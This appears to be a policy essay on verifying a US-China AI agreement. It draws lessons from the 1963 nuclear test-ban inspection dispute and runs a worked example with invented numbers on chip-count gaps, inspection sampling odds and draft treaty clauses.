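Daley's historical example is the attempt in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

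Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and neither came from a technical calculation. A hypothetical case shows how the number of inspections affects the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 53% chance. Good intelligence would raise both chances. Seven inspections would have been a much better deterrent than three, but the United States could not have been sure of catching even one test with either number.

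The two countries never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Negotiators on AI could face the same argument over how many undeclared buildings inspectors may visit. Most doubts about a starting count arise in the first few months, so allowing many visits at the start and fewer later would make more sense than allowing an equal number each year. The parties could also follow the 1963 example and limit only what they can see from outside, such as very large data centres, but a party could then legally spread its chips over many smaller sites.

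The treaty also came nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before that crisis, and that China distrusts arms control partly because it never had a similar shock. But even after the crisis, the American and Soviet governments avoided the dispute over inspections instead of settling it. A frightening AI accident might likewise make Washington and Beijing keen to sign an agreement without making either more willing to open its data centres to inspectors.

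### The sceptics

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms-control negotiators in 2026 and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". They discussed their conclusions with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects an AI disaster with many deaths to bring the American and Chinese presidents together for a direct deal, but says the United States lacks the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped.

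The brothers don't oppose an agreement, and they want the United States to prepare the tools to enforce one before the disaster happens. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* cites Harris's position as a sign that people who distrust China may come to favour treaties as they learn more about AI.

A president can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement, but the next president can abandon it more easily than a treaty. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran, which the Senate never ratified, barely lasted two years. A deal made in an emergency would also leave little time for a starting count. The two governments would have to use whatever records they already had, which is a reason to begin collecting records now.

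MIRI's researchers would make up for the missing technology by first giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips would later replace some of the inspections. Alexander expects the technology needed for Plan A to take only a year or two, though he has an interest in the subject, having recommended grants to organisations developing it.

Physical access to 500 data centres would require 2,500 inspectors, because keeping one on duty day and night takes a staff of about five. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. They add that these inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would need that kind of engineering expertise to judge whether a training log is genuine, though not to count chips.

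Inspectors could therefore replace much of the missing technology, at a small cost compared with that of the chips. But the technology is meant to let outsiders check a chip without seeing everything around it, so relying on inspectors instead would worsen the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. MIRI's researchers accept that their treaty risks leaking sensitive information and would require the United States to give up its lead in AI. They think avoiding human extinction justifies both. A government that considers extinction unlikely will give that reason less weight.

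Other critics, such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to limits on AI in principle, and expect that the United States would obey them and China would not. This objection has some force for declarations too. American technology companies publish accounts and their employees can talk to the press, so a false American figure would be easier to expose than a false Chinese one. The risk is greater under a ceiling, where an honest party would fall behind a cheating one, than under Daley's warning deal, which would let both continue training.

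The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms but advises American officials to avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics, which would include a declared chip count. The Institute for Progress (IFP) instead recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### US-China talks after Shenzhen

President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September, they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. It classes both as confidence-building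 measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals a little more transparent to each other.

The incident channel was not yet operational just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to VOA (2026), and the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. By early December, neither government had publicly announced that the channel was working. The Tribune notes that they have no shared definition of an AI incident and no agreed threshold for using the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the governments would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

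The main result Bessent announced afterwards was about military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes. Counting chips would not help, because the same chips can run AI that advises a general or AI that makes decisions in a general's place.

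In its summary of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but gave no sign of a breakthrough. Public accounts of the meeting do not mention declarations of chips, training runs or models, or ways to verify them. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate. Beijing would now see a request for a chip inventory as part of the US effort to restrict that access.

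Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

It is unclear which officials would prepare the declarations, even if both leaders wanted to exchange them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* names eight Chinese government and military bodies with a stake in AI safety, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The American evaluation process, which began with an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it. Each government would first have to give one office the power to demand figures from companies, the armed forces and the intelligence services.

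## A worked example: two governments whose chip counts differ

This example uses invented numbers. Country A and Country B want to limit large training runs and need a starting count of A's chips. A declares 1.5 million H100-equivalents. B estimates 2.0 million, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.9 million.

The scale is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The width of the range is also realistic. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the 90% range for Nvidia's H100 and H200 output in the last quarter of 2024 runs from 15% below the central estimate to 17% above it. For Huawei's Ascend 910C early that year, it runs from half the central estimate to double, though Epoch AI warns against taking that range too literally.

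A's figure lies inside B's range, so B can't call it false, but it is near the bottom. If B's uncertainty follows the usual lognormal distribution (a skewed bell curve), B should assign about a 10% chance to A having 1.5 million chips or fewer.

### What the missing chips could do

Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The hardware formula gives the number of chips A would need to break the limit:

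chips needed = limit ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

At 989 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, about 32,500 H100s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is about 2% of A's declared stock and a fifteenth of the gap between the two figures. To rule out a secret run by counting chips alone, B would have to know A's total to within about 2%, and the range of B's estimate is far wider. If all 500,000 disputed chips existed and worked together, they would reach the limit in six days.

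The answer changes a great deal with the limit and the length of the run.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 30 days | For 90 days | For a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 980 | 330 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,800 | 3,300 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 98,000 | 32,500 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 980,000 | 325,000 | 80,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A 90-day violation of the 10²⁷ limit would take about two thirds of the disputed chips, so even B's rough estimate would be of some use. At 10²⁴, it would take 330 chips, and no estimate of a national total could be nearly that precise.

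A longer run also makes hiding easier. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, A would need almost 100,000 chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers data centres above that size hard to hide. Over a year, A would need only 8,000, which satellites could easily miss. A would gain little by stretching a run on declared chips, because inspectors can sample those but not hidden ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that if inspectors sample chips at regular intervals, a longer run improves the cheater's chance of escape by less than 5%, because they get more opportunities to test each chip.

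### How large a violation matters

B does not need to find every hidden chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard of reliable warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, which is close to Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty. If A had hidden 32,500 chips, B would have up to 90 days to notice the training run. A larger stock would be easier to find but would leave B less time.

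*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that a run of less than twice the limit may have few consequences, because a model's prediction error falls slowly as compute increases. On that view, B could aim to detect runs of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 65,000 chips for 90 days. The argument is weaker if the agreement is meant to prevent models from gaining one particular dangerous ability, since a model might gain it from a run between one and two times the limit.

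In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker assumes that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. Deliberately assuming a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, he calculates that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the violation. For the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, the same method gives 460 to 4,600 a year. A small inspectorate could manage that, but the calculation covers only chips that inspectors can reach.

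### Checking the declared chips

Suppose 1% of the entries in A's inventory are false. That means 15,000 listed chips are not where A says they are, perhaps because A has moved them to a secret site. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six and a half months. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a genuine entry, so for 299 checks:

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%

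The number of checks needed depends on the share of entries that are false and hardly at all on the size of the inventory. If only 0.1% were false, inspectors would need 2,995 checks to reach the same confidence.

The 299 checks also require a lot of travel. If A has 100 data centres with 15,000 chips each, inspectors checking a truly random sample will have to visit about 95 of them. They could travel less by picking 20 sites at random and checking 15 chips at each. But if all the false entries belong to one data centre that doesn't exist, the chance of catching A falls from 95% to 20%.

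Operators could instead send in randomly chosen chips, as Avellar and Grunewald propose for exports, and fill the empty slots from a reserve stock. That would avoid most of the travel, but A's government could fetch a chip from its secret site and mail it in. To prevent this, inspectors would need to set a deadline of hours or read the chip's serial number while it is still in the rack.

No sample of declared chips can reveal an undeclared site. Suppose inspectors checked all 1.5 million declared chips and found every one. B would then know that A has at least 1.5 million, and ruling out the lower totals would raise B's central estimate slightly, to about 2.05 million. B might also trust A more after this result, but a careful cheat would make sure that its declared chips passed inspection.

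### Visiting undeclared sites

Suppose B's intelligence agencies list 400 buildings in A that draw enough power for at least 10,000 chips, and A must accept 20 challenge visits. If A had spread 500,000 hidden chips over 50 of the buildings, 20 random visits would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of them. If it had hidden 32,500 chips in a single building, the chance would be 5%.

Visits that find nothing are likewise stronger evidence against many hidden sites than against one. If B had thought it equally likely that A had 50 hidden sites or none, 20 fruitless visits should lower its probability of 50 sites from 50% to about 6%. If B had thought one hidden site and none equally likely, the same visits should lower its probability of one site only to 49%. A quota of visits can therefore show that most of the gap isn't real, but it can't rule out the smallest stock that would break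 the limit. To rule that out, B needs an informant or some other reason to choose the right building.

The list of candidate sites grows quickly when smaller sites are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power 100 H100s. The list may also omit a hidden data centre. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a violator could put one inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out, or pump its heat into a large body of water. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a violator could divide a training run among existing data centres, and recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings.

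Public research can shorten the list by identifying ordinary data centres. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier version that covered 15% of the chips.

### How the starting count ages

The hidden chips matter less over time if the rest of the stock grows and inspectors track every new chip. Suppose A really has 1.5 million chips in total and 5% of them, or 75,000, are hidden. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, then after two years:

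hidden share = 5% ÷ 2.5² = 0.8%

The growth rate is Epoch AI's *Data Insights* figure for world chip sales since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. But Epoch AI estimates that sales grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, and it sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. A country under export controls might also grow its stock more slowly than the world does.

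In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power measured at 8 bits. Old hidden chips' share of the world's capacity to run agents would therefore fall even faster than their share of its H100-equivalents.

The dilution depends heavily on tracking the new chips. A would add about 7.9 million H100-equivalents over the two years, and if inspectors missed just 1% of them, the hidden stock would double. The dilution also depends on the agreement allowing growth. If A could add only 10% a year, the hidden share would still be 4.1% after two years. Errors in the starting count therefore matter for longer under agreements that restrict chips more tightly.

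Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Estimates of their progress are much less certain than sales figures, so this example assumes a threefold improvement each year. After two years, the 75,000 hidden chips could do as much as 675,000 could at the start. The declared chips would improve too, so the hidden share would still be 0.8%. The ageing of the count should therefore reassure B if it mainly fears that A will overtake it. But if B fears that anyone might build a model above some fixed level of danger, it has more reason to worry as the count ages, because after two years A could reach that level with a ninth of the computation.

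To keep up, the parties could lower the limit from 10²⁶ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A would then need only 3,600 hidden chips for a 90-day violation, or 0.04% of its enlarged stock. The count had to be accurate to 2% at the start and would have to be about 50 times more accurate two years later.

### The case for an incomplete start

Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that governments should begin with an incomplete verification system and make it easy to improve. The strongest nuclear verification systems all replaced weaker ones. IAEA inspectors covered only research and experimental reactors at first, long before they looked for undeclared plants. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Governments that would once have rejected short-notice inspections accepted them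 after some years of milder ones.

However, Baker also writes that the early system's negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret nuclear plants, and thought most states couldn't build a complete set of plants on their own. After Iraq proved them wrong, the IAEA's members could approve some improvements by majority vote, but each state had to ratify the Additional Protocol, which took years longer. He concludes that the first agreement should give inspectors flexible powers, but acknowledges that governments can also use flexibility to weaken a system.

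The nuclear record offers less support for a weak start in AI than in nuclear inspections. The inspectors' blind spot lasted about two decades, and they were lucky that Iraq had not finished a bomb. A government with a hidden stock of chips could break a limit within days or months, so A and B would need to write the improvements into the first agreement.

### Seven clauses and two versions of Country A

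To test such a text, imagine two versions of Country A that both declare 1.5 million chips. Honest A has 1.6 million but has lost track of 100,000 in bankrupt companies and university laboratories. Cheating A has 1.7 million and is hiding 200,000.

The agreement would open with a provisional count that records both A's figure of 1.5 million chips and B's estimate of 2.0 million, a compromise that the negotiators in Vienna never reached. If A is honest, it would not have to certify a figure it can't prove, but if it is cheating, it would have to sign a false one, which later evidence could contradict, as happened to Syria. B could record an inflated estimate, so it should have to break its figure down into imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity.

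With that breakdown, the parties can agree on common definitions. Suppose B had included 220,000 chips that A's companies rent abroad, and had added another 80,000 by using a different number format to convert A's domestically made chips. Once both sides list rented chips separately and use one conversion table, B's estimate falls to 1.7 million without any inspection. The remaining gap of 200,000 chips is still six times what A would need for a secret training run. If A is cheating, it may claim that some of its hidden chips fall outside the definitions, as the Soviet Union did with its naval tanks. A should then have to state how many chips it is excluding.

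During a six-month correction period, A could add chips to its declaration without penalty. Honest A searches its records and finds 70,000 of the missing 100,000. Cheating A would prefer to wait until inspectors name a secret site and only then declare the chips there, so the correction period should end for each site when inspectors name it. Cheating A might also admit to 50,000 chips to look honest, but B would still gain because those chips would come under inspection. If the agreement froze stocks at the declared level, either version of A might be tempted to declare chips that don't exist, so inspectors should check every batch of additions.

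Baseline inspections could easily punish the wrong country. Suppose 3% of honest A's entries contain clerical mistakes, such as a mistyped serial number or the wrong rack. A sample of 299 would turn up about nine mistakes, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 9,000. Cheating A would pass, because its inventory of the 1.5 million chips it wants inspectors to see is perfect. Inspectors should therefore treat a chip that the operator can produce the same day differently from one it can't produce at all, and respond to many small mistakes with a recount.

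Under the quota of challenge visits, both versions of A could face the searches described above. Either might refuse one, honest A because the building houses military computers and cheating A because it houses hidden chips. Inspectors would not know which reason was true, as was the case after North Korea's refusal. If the agreement also limits the number of chips, it could penalize refusal. Until the visit takes place, A's count would include as many chips as the building's power supply could run, or about 20,000 for a 20-megawatt site. Honest A could then keep its military secret by giving up some room under its limit. Cheating A could do the same, but it would gain much less from hiding the chips.

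A joint commission of officials from both governments would maintain the count and hear explanations. Honest A could bring it suppliers' invoices and bankruptcy records for the 30,000 chips it still can't find. Cheating A could use the commission to stall, so every question needs a deadline, after which the chips stay recorded as unexplained. The commission is also the natural body to hold Baker's flexible powers, which would let it update the list of covered chips or approve a new way of checking them without sending the treaty back for ratification, though either government could block a change.

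The final clause would tighten the limit on training runs as the unexplained gap in chip counts closes, because B can have little confidence in a limit that a training run on the unexplained chips could exceed within 90 days.

| Unexplained chips | Largest run they could complete in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 200,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 32,500 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3,250 | 10²⁵ FLOP |

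The agreement could start with a limit of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and lower it as the parties account for more chips. If B were more cautious, it would start from the top of its range, assuming 1.4 million missing chips and a limit of 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Even if A is honest, it can't close the gap by itself. After its corrections, A declares 1.57 million chips, while B still estimates 1.7 million. Of the 130,000-chip difference, 100,000 exist only in B's estimate, so A can never show them to B. The agreement must therefore require B to lower its estimate by a set amount when visits find nothing. Otherwise, B could keep the gap open indefinitely if it wanted to continue its own large training runs.

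If A were cheating, it would also want the gap to stay open, because it would benefit from a loose limit. B could offer something in return for closing the gap, such as permission to buy more chips, or the agreement could lower the limit on fixed dates and let either side leave if the gap is still too large. Both governments would have to act quickly, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, the number of unexplained chips would have to fall from 200,000 to about 67,000 after one year and 22,000 after two just to keep the danger constant.
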